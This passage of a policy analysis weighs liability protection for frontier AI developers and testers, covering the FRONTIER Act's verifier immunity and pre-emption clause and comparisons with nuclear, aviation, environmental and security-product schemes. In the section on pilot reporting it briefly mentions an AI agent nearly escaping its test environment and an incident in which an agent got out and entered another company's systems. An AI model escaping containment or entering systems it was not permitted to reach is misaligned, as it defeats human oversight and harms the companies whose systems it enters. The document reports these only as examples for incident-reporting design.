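The main argument for section 5(q) is that few organisations would assess a frontier model if one disaster could bankrupt them. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face a claim for billions. In theory a careful verifier isn't liable for negligence, but a jury that has just seen a disaster may doubt that the verifier was careful.

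Rating agencies demonstrated this fairly clearly in 2010. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had exempted them from a kind of liability for ratings that companies quoted when offering securities to the public. When the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption, the major agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings. Public offerings of securities backed by assets such as car loans had to disclose ratings, so those offerings stalled. SEC staff almost immediately told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out and later extended that permission indefinitely.

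But the agencies kept rating bonds and withdrew only from the use of their ratings that exposed them to the new liability. An AI verifier could not do the same, because the assessment itself would expose it to liability.

The opposing argument is that fear of lawsuits keeps testers careful. Some evidence for this comes from financial auditors. In 1995 the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act made it harder for American investors to sue auditors, limited many auditors to paying their own share of the damages, and paused discovery while a judge considered a request for dismissal, much as section 5(q) would. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, looked at the last audit reports of several hundred companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After allowing for factors such as a company's size and financial distress, they found that auditors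 were less likely after the Act than before it to have warned that the company might not survive.

The study compares two periods, so another change in the 1990s could explain part of the drop. It also looked only at companies that failed, and auditors may have given fewer false alarms to companies that survived. But the 1995 Act still let people sue auditors for fraud, including for financial loss, so section 5(q) would remove much more of a tester's liability than that Act did.

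More liability does not necessarily make testers more accurate either. Besides repealing the exemption, Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to July 2010 with those issued afterwards. Other things equal, a bond's odds of being rated below investment grade were about a fifth higher after the Act. The agencies also gave more false warnings, meaning low ratings for bonds that did not default within a year, and investors reacted less to downgrades. The financial crisis makes this comparison uncertain too, but the results fit the idea that testers who fear lawsuits protect themselves by warning too often. If an AI verifier did that, the Under Secretary would have trouble telling which weaknesses mattered.

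The effect of immunity also depends on the verifier's size. In a hypothetical example, $1 million of extra work on an assessment lowers the chance of missing a flaw that causes a $5 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. That prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, so the work is worth doing. A small verifier with $50 million to lose would save only $25,000 in expected damages by doing it, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect how carefully it worked. A large accounting firm that could pay the whole $5 billion would have a good reason to do the work, but a stronger reason to refuse the job. Immunity would therefore do most to attract large, established firms, and would barely reduce care at small ones.

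The risk of losing a licence could make both kinds of firm careful. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one, so careless work could be exposed before it led to a disaster. If these checks exposed careless work 10% of the time, and a licence was worth $30 million in future profits, careless work would cost a verifier $3 million on average, more than the $1 million it would save.

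Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, said in the organisation's announcement that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, that accountability would mostly consist of the threat of losing a licence. The threat would work only if the Under Secretary ordered enough checks and was willing to act on the results. If only two verifiers had licences, revoking one would leave several developers without an assessor, so the Under Secretary might well hesitate. Verifiers would also still depend on business from the developers that chose them.

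Protecting verifiers from claims of ordinary carelessness seems reasonable. The developer controls the model and can usually pay far more than the verifier, so victims would lose little money as long as they could still sue the developer. But the bill has no fund to compensate victims when the developer cannot pay.

The case for protecting verifiers from claims over deliberate concealment is much weaker, since the risk of being sued for lying would not deter an honest organisation from taking the work. Congress could cap the damages a verifier owes for carelessness and leave it fully liable for deliberate wrongdoing. The European Commission made a similar recommendation in 2008, when it asked member states to limit financial auditors' liability except where auditors intentionally breached their duties.

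### Whether lawsuits against developers survive

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. Tort law is mostly state law, so a federal AI statute could take away victims' claims against developers even if it doesn't mention those claims.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law or "other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification concerning those risks, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft would have reached further, to state rules on how developers build models. Saxena reports that it would have displaced California's law on disclosing training data, for example. But the draft's restriction on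 states would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 9 has no expiry date.

Ordinary tort claims should survive because the section preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence and product liability apply to everyone. It also preserves state laws that protect minors from AI. Most tort claims concern how a developer designed or released a model, whereas the three areas concern what it must disclose, report or let others check. A family could therefore still sue over a chatbot's design, and a company could still sue if an AI agent had entered its systems.

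The bill does not say this explicitly, however, and developers would probably challenge it in court. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a federal law on medical devices included duties under state tort law. If a jury found a developer negligent for failing to publish a warning about a catastrophic risk or to hire an outside evaluator, the developer could cite that case, because those duties resemble the ones that section 9 takes away from the states. The plaintiff would reply that the duty to take reasonable care applies to everybody. That is the better reading, but adding a sentence to the bill that preserves tort claims would avoid years of argument.

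The bill would affect some lawsuits indirectly. If it overrode SB 53 or SB 315, a plaintiff could no longer use a breach of that state law as proof of carelessness and would have to point to a breach of the federal rules instead. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, should survive because it does not require developers to disclose, audit or report anything.

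### What Bessent rejected and what developers had asked for

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold the creators liable for what they build. He described the laboratories as offering to slow down in exchange for a waiver, and urged both houses of Congress not to consider one. A week later he repeated that the government would not be a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

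Bessent spoke days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. He presumably meant a waiver of antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to slow down. The waiver would have let Anthropic discuss safety with its rivals, but would not have stopped anyone harmed by Anthropic's models from suing.

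Bessent's description fits OpenAI better, since the company had backed the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 in April. But by the time he testified, it had also supported SB 315, which includes compulsory outside audits but no shield.

Bessent's confidence in liability is also hard to justify for very large disasters, where the damages can exceed anything a developer could pay. Compulsory verification is partly meant to address that problem, and he did not have to choose between verification and liability, because the FRONTIER Act would also keep developers liable.

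In October, Politico published the confidential text of Anthropic's draft bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Developers could pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's report. Neither that summary nor Baker Botts's mentions any protection from lawsuits for developers or evaluators.

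Critics of the draft have concentrated on the government's power to stop a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before the government could stop a model, and would bar other federal agencies from suspending one at all. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and defend it in court afterwards.

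Amodei took a clearer position on liability on 30 November, when he published an outline for federal legislation. It would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would place evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the rules would add to existing tort law and that companies would remain liable even if they complied. States could also pass stricter rules, which Anthropic's October draft would have prevented in some areas. The outline therefore proposes heavier scrutiny than any earlier bill that offered developers a liability shield, but does not ask for one.

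### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

Since then Democrats have won both chambers. Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit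 requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

Under Trahan's version, states could presumably keep stricter audit rules, and plaintiffs there could still rely on breaches of them. The report does not mention any change to the verifiers' immunity. Like the RISE Act, the bill will expire on 3 January 2027 if it has not passed, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce it.

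## What liability protection did in other hazardous industries

No American law yet protects frontier developers from victims' lawsuits in return for outside testing, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. Congress or a federal agency has offered some protection to makers of security equipment, nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers, factories and pilots. Researchers have studied a few of these schemes closely, but others have run for decades without anyone establishing whether they made people safer.

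### Security products under the SAFETY Act

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies were reluctant to sell security products for civilian use because one missed attack could bring enormous claims. Congress passed the SAFETY Act (Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies) in 2002 to change this, as East Idaho News' *MGM Resorts denies liability for Las Vegas shooting, asks courts for protection* explains. The "technologies" include services such as stadium guards.

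The Act is the closest match to the trade that some AI developers want, because a government agency examines evidence about a product before its seller gets any protection. The seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which can grant two main levels of approval:

- **Designation** caps what the seller can owe after an act of terrorism. The cap equals the amount of liability insurance that the department tells the seller to carry. Victims must sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages.
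- **Certification** adds a defence that courts developed for companies building military equipment to the government's specifications. The department must first review the design and conclude that the product is safe and will work as intended. A court then presumes that the defence applies, and victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

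Suppose the train station in the earlier example had a chemical detector that failed to sound, and the injured bystanders could prove that its manufacturer had been careless. If the department had designated the detector and required $25 million of insurance, the bystanders could recover at most $25 million of their $40 million loss from the manufacturer. If the department had also certified the detector, they would probably recover nothing from the manufacturer unless it had misled the department.

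That presumption is far stronger than the one in the May 2025 version of SB 813, which any admissible contrary evidence could overcome. But like a recklessness threshold, it can protect a manufacturer that never looked for a flaw, because that manufacturer has not misled anyone about it. The department can reduce this problem by asking for more tests before it approves a product. It also has less reason to be lenient than a private certifier, because it does not depend on applicants for its income.

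Approvals came slowly at first. The department had expected 1,000 applications, but by May 2004 it had received 19 full applications and approved none, according to Crowell & Moring's *Safety Act Red Tape Wins The First Round* (2004). Three committee chairmen in Congress complained that red tape was delaying important technology. Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007) cites department figures of 3 approvals in 2004, 46 in 2005, 84 in 2006 and 29 in the first eight months of 2007. HSToday reports that the total had passed 1,000 after 15 years of approvals.

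These numbers show that sellers wanted the protection, but they are weak evidence that it brought new products into use. For example, several professional football and baseball stadiums have obtained approval, but they would presumably hire guards and search bags anyway.

The one prominent attempt to use the SAFETY Act in court ended without a ruling. In October 2017 a gunman killed 58 people at a music festival in Las Vegas, on land owned by MGM Resorts. MGM's security contractor had approval under the Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors, claiming a Sept. 11-era terrorism law* (2018), MGM sued survivors in July 2018, asking federal courts to declare that this approval protected MGM as well. A favourable ruling could have ended about 2,500 potential claims at once, according to The Conversation's *MGM is suing the victims of the worst mass shooting*.

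MGM first had to establish that the shooting was an act of terrorism. The law firm Venable (2018) pointed out that the Secretary of Homeland Security makes this decision, and that no Secretary had yet made it for a mass shooting. MGM later settled with the victims for up to $800 million. The cap and the presumption therefore remain essentially untested, more than twenty years after Congress created them.

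The case for the Act also fits security products better than it fits AI models. If a detector misses an attack, the people in the station are usually no worse off than if nobody had installed it, whereas a frontier model can help the attacker. Congress wanted to stop liability from keeping life-saving products off the market, but keeping a model that might assist with chemical weapons off the market for longer could save lives.

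A detector also does only one thing, so the department can test whether it works. An approval typically lasts at least five years, during which a developer might release a dozen models. An AI version of the Act would work best for something narrow and stable, such as a tool that screens orders for dangerous DNA sequences.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear operators, but a company that wants to run a commercial reactor cannot choose to stay out of the scheme. It must buy insurance, and it must promise to help pay for accidents at other companies' plants. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out who would pay after an accident at one large reactor:

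| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above roughly $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | Not specified |

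In return for the cap, operators give up protections that other defendants have. The operator takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier made the faulty part. After a severe release of radiation, it must also waive most of its legal defences. Victims then do not have to prove that anyone was careless, which puts them in a much better position than the families now suing AI developers.

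The scheme worked well for victims in its largest test so far. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

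No American accident has used up the first layer, so nobody knows how well the shared fund would work. It would pay slowly, because owners would owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor and would take more than six years to contribute the full $158 million.

The fund might also be too small. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, which would leave victims dependent on Congress for almost half of their losses.

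Nuclear operators do not pay for damage above the Price-Anderson cap, so they receive a subsidy equal to the expected cost of that damage. Economists have struggled to measure it because the worst accidents have never happened in the United States. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover to infer how likely insurers thought smaller accidents were. They fitted a curve through this and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then calculated how much of the expected damage lay above the cap.

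One study estimated the subsidy at $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982, when the liability cap was $560 million. Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988, which reduced the subsidy. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes an annual figure of $32 million from the same study, in 2001 dollars.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $60 million to between $6 million and $15 million. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, cites a lower estimate of $2.3 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a large reactor sells each year.

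All of these estimates depend on the probability of an accident, for which there is little data. This problem would be worse for AI. A legislature that capped developers' liability for a disaster could be giving them a trivial subsidy or an enormous one, and would have little way of telling which. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors can generally be trusted to choose good projects if they face the full consequences. A cap removes some of those consequences in the worst accidents.

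**Shared payment and oversight among operators**

If a nuclear accident caused $10 billion of damage, reactor owners would share the $9.5 billion above the first $500 million, paying $100 million for each reactor they own. An owner with ten reactors would pay $1 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant, so it has a reason to care how carefully other companies run their plants.

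The company that caused the accident also pays only $100 million for the reactor involved, so once the first layer runs out, it bears about 1% of any further damage to the public. The prospect of losing an expensive power station is probably a stronger incentive to prevent accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, concluded that raising these shared payments gives owners more incentive to install safety systems, but the payments remain small compared with the harm a major accident could do.

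American nuclear operators police one another. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance in front of the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that one company's accident could shut down the whole industry. That fear probably did more to make them police one another than their obligation to share the cost of accidents, which had existed since the mid-1970s without producing anything like the institute.

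Peer pressure also had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left. The institute seems to have had much more influence once the government had shown that it would act.

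American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of cover, also inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, according to Trout. The insurers' ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the institute's private safety index, so they appear to measure something real. But the pool has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation, even though it has had decades to learn about the risk.

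A similar fund for frontier AI would give each member a much larger stake in the others' conduct. If five developers shared the cost of a $10 billion disaster, each would owe about $2 billion. However, AI developers compete for the same customers, so they might hide problems from an inspector who worked for their rivals, or exaggerate a rival's problems to delay its next model. Electricity companies lost little by showing one another their weaknesses, because they mostly served separate regions when they set up their institute.

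Price-Anderson's liability cap helped persuade companies to enter the nuclear industry, but the law then made them buy the insurance, join the fund and submit to federal inspection. The Act is therefore not good evidence that a cap can persuade companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, although Kierans and colleagues see it as such and suggest that the same approach could attract AI developers to certification. A voluntary AI scheme would offer the cap without making companies meet such requirements.

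### Small aircraft and the General Aviation Revitalization Act

By the early 1990s, American manufacturers of small aircraft were facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna had stopped making small aircraft and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old.

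Manufacturers did not have to do anything new to get this protection, but their aircraft had already passed a federal safety review. The Act keeps them liable if they knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a relevant danger or withheld required information from it. Production recovered after the Act passed, and Cessna and Piper returned to the market.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how the law affected safety. Such effects are normally hard to study because a change in liability affects manufacturers and users at the same time. But manufacturers had designed and sold the older planes many years before the law changed, and could do little by then to make them safer or more dangerous. Any sudden change in accidents therefore probably came from the people who owned and flew them.

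The study followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after 1994, and allowed for differences in model, age and year of manufacture. When an aircraft was no longer covered by liability, its chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66%.

Several checks support this result:

- Among planes that turned 18 after the Act had passed, accidents fell by almost the same amount.
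- When the researchers pretended that Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared.
- A narrower comparison, between planes aged 17 and 19, suggested a fall of about 15%, although the result was not statistically significant.

In his 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok gives a figure of 13.6% from the version he and Helland published in 2012.

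Their explanation is that pilots and owners became more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Owners retired some older planes, and the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds, though it was already uncommon and the data cover only two years after the Act.

The researchers also examined accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. Because chance determined which aircraft had these accidents, their pilots should resemble pilots in general. After the Act, the pilots in this group who flew older planes were more likely to wear seat belts, to have filed a flight plan and to have had the aircraft inspected in the past year.

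The effect on deaths is less certain. The 2008 paper estimated that the Act prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others. When it separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had clearly declined. The researchers had little confidence in that breakdown because each category contained so few accidents. According to Tabarrok, the later version found fewer accidents of both kinds when mechanical failure was not involved, as one would expect if pilots had changed their behaviour.

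Liability may have made flying more dangerous in another way. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this. Pilots kept flying old planes or built their own, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in those years, so liability may not explain the whole drop. Still, when fear of lawsuits keeps a new product off the market, people may use something worse.

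A bystander at the train station could not respond as pilots did, because she does not know that a criminal is using a model to plan an attack and has no precaution to take. Taking away her right to sue would make the developer less careful without making her any safer. Congress recognised this difference in the 1994 aviation Act, which does not apply to people who were outside the aircraft. Someone whose house is hit by a 30-year-old plane, for example, can still sue the manufacturer.

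A company in Hugging Face's position has more control because it can improve its own security. But it already has to defend itself against ordinary criminals and usually cannot collect damages from them, so losing the right to sue a developer would probably not change its precautions much.

Users of chatbots are closer to pilots. Some could check medical advice or limit how long their children spend talking to a chatbot, but they would need to know which risks to guard against. Helland and Tabarrok warn that their result may not apply elsewhere because aviation has heavy regulation and plenty of public safety information. Pilots also have to pass tests before they can fly, so they are better able to judge the risk of flying at night than a 14-year-old in distress is to judge the risks of using a chatbot.

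The professionals covered by the RISE Act are the best match for pilots, because doctors and lawyers are trained and can decide when to rely on a tool. But unlike a pilot, who may die in a crash after taking a risk, a doctor who relies too heavily on an AI system mostly endangers the patient.

The study also does not show how developers would behave if a legislature protected new models. The 1994 Act left manufacturers liable for the first 18 years of an aircraft's life, so they still had good reason to design new planes carefully. An equivalent rule for AI would protect developers only after a model had been in use for a long time. It would matter little for a model that the developer runs itself and withdraws after a year or two, but it could matter for a model with published weights, which people may keep using and modifying long after the developer has stopped working on it.

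### Factories that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a trade since 1995 that leaves victims' lawsuits alone. Under its audit policy, a company that finds its own violation of environmental law and reports it can avoid much of the penalty. In the version in force since 2000, the company must:

1. find the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already requires;
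2. report it within 21 days, before the government or someone suing the company would have found it anyway;
3. correct it, normally within 60 days, and take steps to stop it from happening again;
4. cooperate with the agency.

The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious actual harm. A company that meets every condition, and found the problem through a regular audit or compliance system, pays none of the part of the penalty that is based on how serious the violation was. If it found the problem by chance, the agency cuts that part by 75%. The agency can also make the company pay back whatever it saved by breaking the law.

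In the AI worked example, a developer that loses 30% of its cases saves $5 million by not looking for a flaw. If a regulator required a test and the developer later admitted skipping it, the regulator could, under a policy like EPA's, waive the fine but still collect the $5 million, so the developer would have gained nothing by waiting.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who have studied the policy in most detail, asked in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) which facilities report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to do so if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement, or if they were in places where the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Both the promise of leniency and the visible risk of getting caught therefore encouraged self-reporting.

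Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that after facilities reported themselves, regulators shifted their attention away from them. On average, these facilities went on to improve both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. The researchers concluded that regulators had been right to trust them, despite the risk that a company might confess to something small to keep inspectors away from something large.

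Results varied a lot around that average. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), also by Short and Toffel, used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. It found that facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a bad compliance record, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to follow through.

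Companies may also report mainly small problems. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and often concerned paperwork rather than pollution. This pattern may be partly harmless, because a company with a good audit system should catch problems while they are small. But a large number of disclosures is poor evidence that a scheme is uncovering serious dangers.

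Much of this policy would transfer to AI. A regulator could waive fines for developers that looked for flaws beyond what the law required, reported them promptly and fixed them. It would need to allow for flaws that nobody knows how to fix in 60 days, which are more common in language models than in factories. It would also need fines large enough that developers would want to avoid them, and inspectors who might find a flaw before the developer reported it. The federal government has neither for most frontier AI risks. Even then, fear of victims' lawsuits could keep a developer from reporting.

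### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake while approaching the same airport and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

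The FAA responded by asking pilots to report dangerous incidents, but many were wary of reporting themselves to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral collector of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before analysts share what they have learned. NASA also returns the part of the form that contains the reporter's name, so it keeps little identifying information that anyone could later demand.

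A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The FAA may still record the violation, and the pilot cannot use the protection if the FAA has found that they committed another violation in the previous five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. The protection does not stop an injured passenger from suing the pilot or the airline.

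The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to issue alerts about hazards such as confusing runway markings. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody appears to have separated the effect of the reports from theirs. The number of reports is also not a measure of how often a particular mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary. The best evidence for the system is that it regularly collects information about near misses that the FAA would otherwise have struggled to get.

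An AI version could let engineers report near misses to an organisation with no power to punish them. If a safeguard stopped an agent from leaving its test environment, for example, other developers would benefit from knowing how it nearly escaped, and nobody outside the company would have suffered a loss that a lawsuit could compensate. If the agent did get out and enter another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face, the incident would be an accident and the protection would not apply.

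Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have pilot's licences, so a report without a name or flight number could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their systems differ in ways that experts would recognise. A report detailed enough to be useful might well identify the developer, and perhaps the team.

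Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, because they will fly the same routes again. An AI engineer who reports a near miss may delay a product and annoy their employer without becoming any safer. A reporting system for AI would therefore need to protect employees from retaliation by the developer as well as from government penalties.

### Conditions that the more successful schemes shared

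Four of these schemes arguably succeeded. Price-Anderson compensated people quickly after Three Mile Island, the aviation Act coincided with fewer accidents, EPA's audit policy attracted companies that then improved, and NASA's system collected information that nobody else was getting. The SAFETY Act attracted many sellers, but its effects on safety and on victims remain unknown.

Nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers, factories and pilots all had a regulator before they had a safe harbour, and it could inspect them and punish violations whether or not they had earned any protection. Short and Toffel's results suggest that this matters a great deal, since facilities were more likely to report their own violations, and to keep their promises afterwards, when inspectors were active. Frontier developers in the United States have no equivalent regulator. CAISI tests models by agreement, and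 Illinois's compulsory audits do not start until 2028.

People outside the industry also kept a way to recover their losses. The EPA and NASA schemes waive only government penalties. Price-Anderson limits claims but makes up to $16.3 billion available to pay them, and the aviation Act preserves the claims of people on the ground. SB 3444 would not have met this condition because it offered disaster victims nothing in exchange for their claims.

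Each scheme also protected companies or individuals from a particular liability that legislators or regulators could describe in advance, such as damages for a radiation release or a fine for an unintentional flying error. None excused a company from liability for everything its product might do in return for passing one kind of test. The closest equivalent for AI would be relief from a specific penalty when a developer finds, reports and fixes a specific flaw. Of the four agencies, only EPA made fixing the problem a condition of protection, and the evidence that protected companies later behaved better is strongest for its policy.

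## How relief for passing tests can weaken accountability

The EPA waives a penalty after a factory has found, reported and fixed a particular violation. A developer that earned legal protection by passing a test, by contrast, would receive it before anyone knew what harm its model might do. This creates several problems. Each has a partial remedy, but the remedies cost money or reduce the protection, and because participation is voluntary, developers can decline if the offer is no longer worth accepting.

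### A minimum standard that becomes a maximum

In American law, following a safety regulation usually does not prove that a company took enough care. A full compliance defence would instead protect any developer that met the standard, so the developer would have no legal reason to do more.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, explains why most safety law combines standards with lawsuits. A regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too lax for the most dangerous. Each company knows its own risks better, but it takes too little care if victims might not sue or if it could not pay them in full. When companies face both, the standard sets a minimum level of care and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it.

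An earlier draft, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), works through an example in which an accident could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes it. If nobody could sue, the best single standard would make everyone spend $86 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and everyone has $80,000 to pay damages, the regulator can lower the standard to $70. That standard only changes how much people spend if they could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of lawsuits already makes everyone else spend more than $70.

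If a legislature then protected anyone who met the $70 standard from lawsuits, everyone would spend $70 on care. In the example, someone who could cause $100,000 of harm would save about $19 on care and add about $77 of expected harm. A standard that works well alongside lawsuits can therefore be far too weak to replace them. Before granting a compliance defence, a legislature would have to raise the standard to the level it would choose if nobody could sue.

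Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that a company can pay damages and that victims will sue, but that the company does not know how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes both an accident and a finding of negligence less likely. A company that knows roughly what courts require may take too much care, because a little more can almost guarantee that it wins. It may take too little if it has very little idea what they require, because extra care then barely changes its chance of winning.

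Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. The standard for frontier AI is also uncertain, since no verdict has settled how much testing is enough. A minimum standard would help, but Kolstad and colleagues conclude that it should generally be lower than the level of care that is best for society, as long as victims can still sue. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further assumption, which they consider mild.

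In some cases in Shavell's model, a full defence would not reduce safety. If victims sue only half the time and every potential defendant has just $60,000, fear of lawsuits is too weak to make anyone spend more than the $86 standard. A full defence would then change nobody's behaviour, though victims would lose their compensation. The same is true if companies badly underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. The worst AI disasters may meet these conditions, because developers could never pay for them and intelligence agencies may know more about some of the risks.

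*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes a more positive case for such relief. In its model, courts sometimes hold companies liable for failing to take precautions that their safe designs did not need. Fear of such mistakes keeps useful products off the market, and the government cannot correct this with subsidies. A regulator can help by identifying safe designs in advance and limiting their makers' liability.

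They find that the protection should be complete only if the regulator never passes an unsafe design, or if the product is so valuable that society gains even from an unsafe version without extra precautions. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce the damages. They suggest that complete protection might suit vaccines and other medicines, but not aeroplanes.

The model in an earlier example was worth $39 million to its developer and users together. If a dangerous version would cause $50 million of expected harm, and a certifier might pass it by mistake, complete protection from liability would not be justified. Complete protection might be justified for a medical tool that saved many lives and could do only modest damage. Frontier models have so many uses that a legislature would struggle to say which of these cases they resemble.

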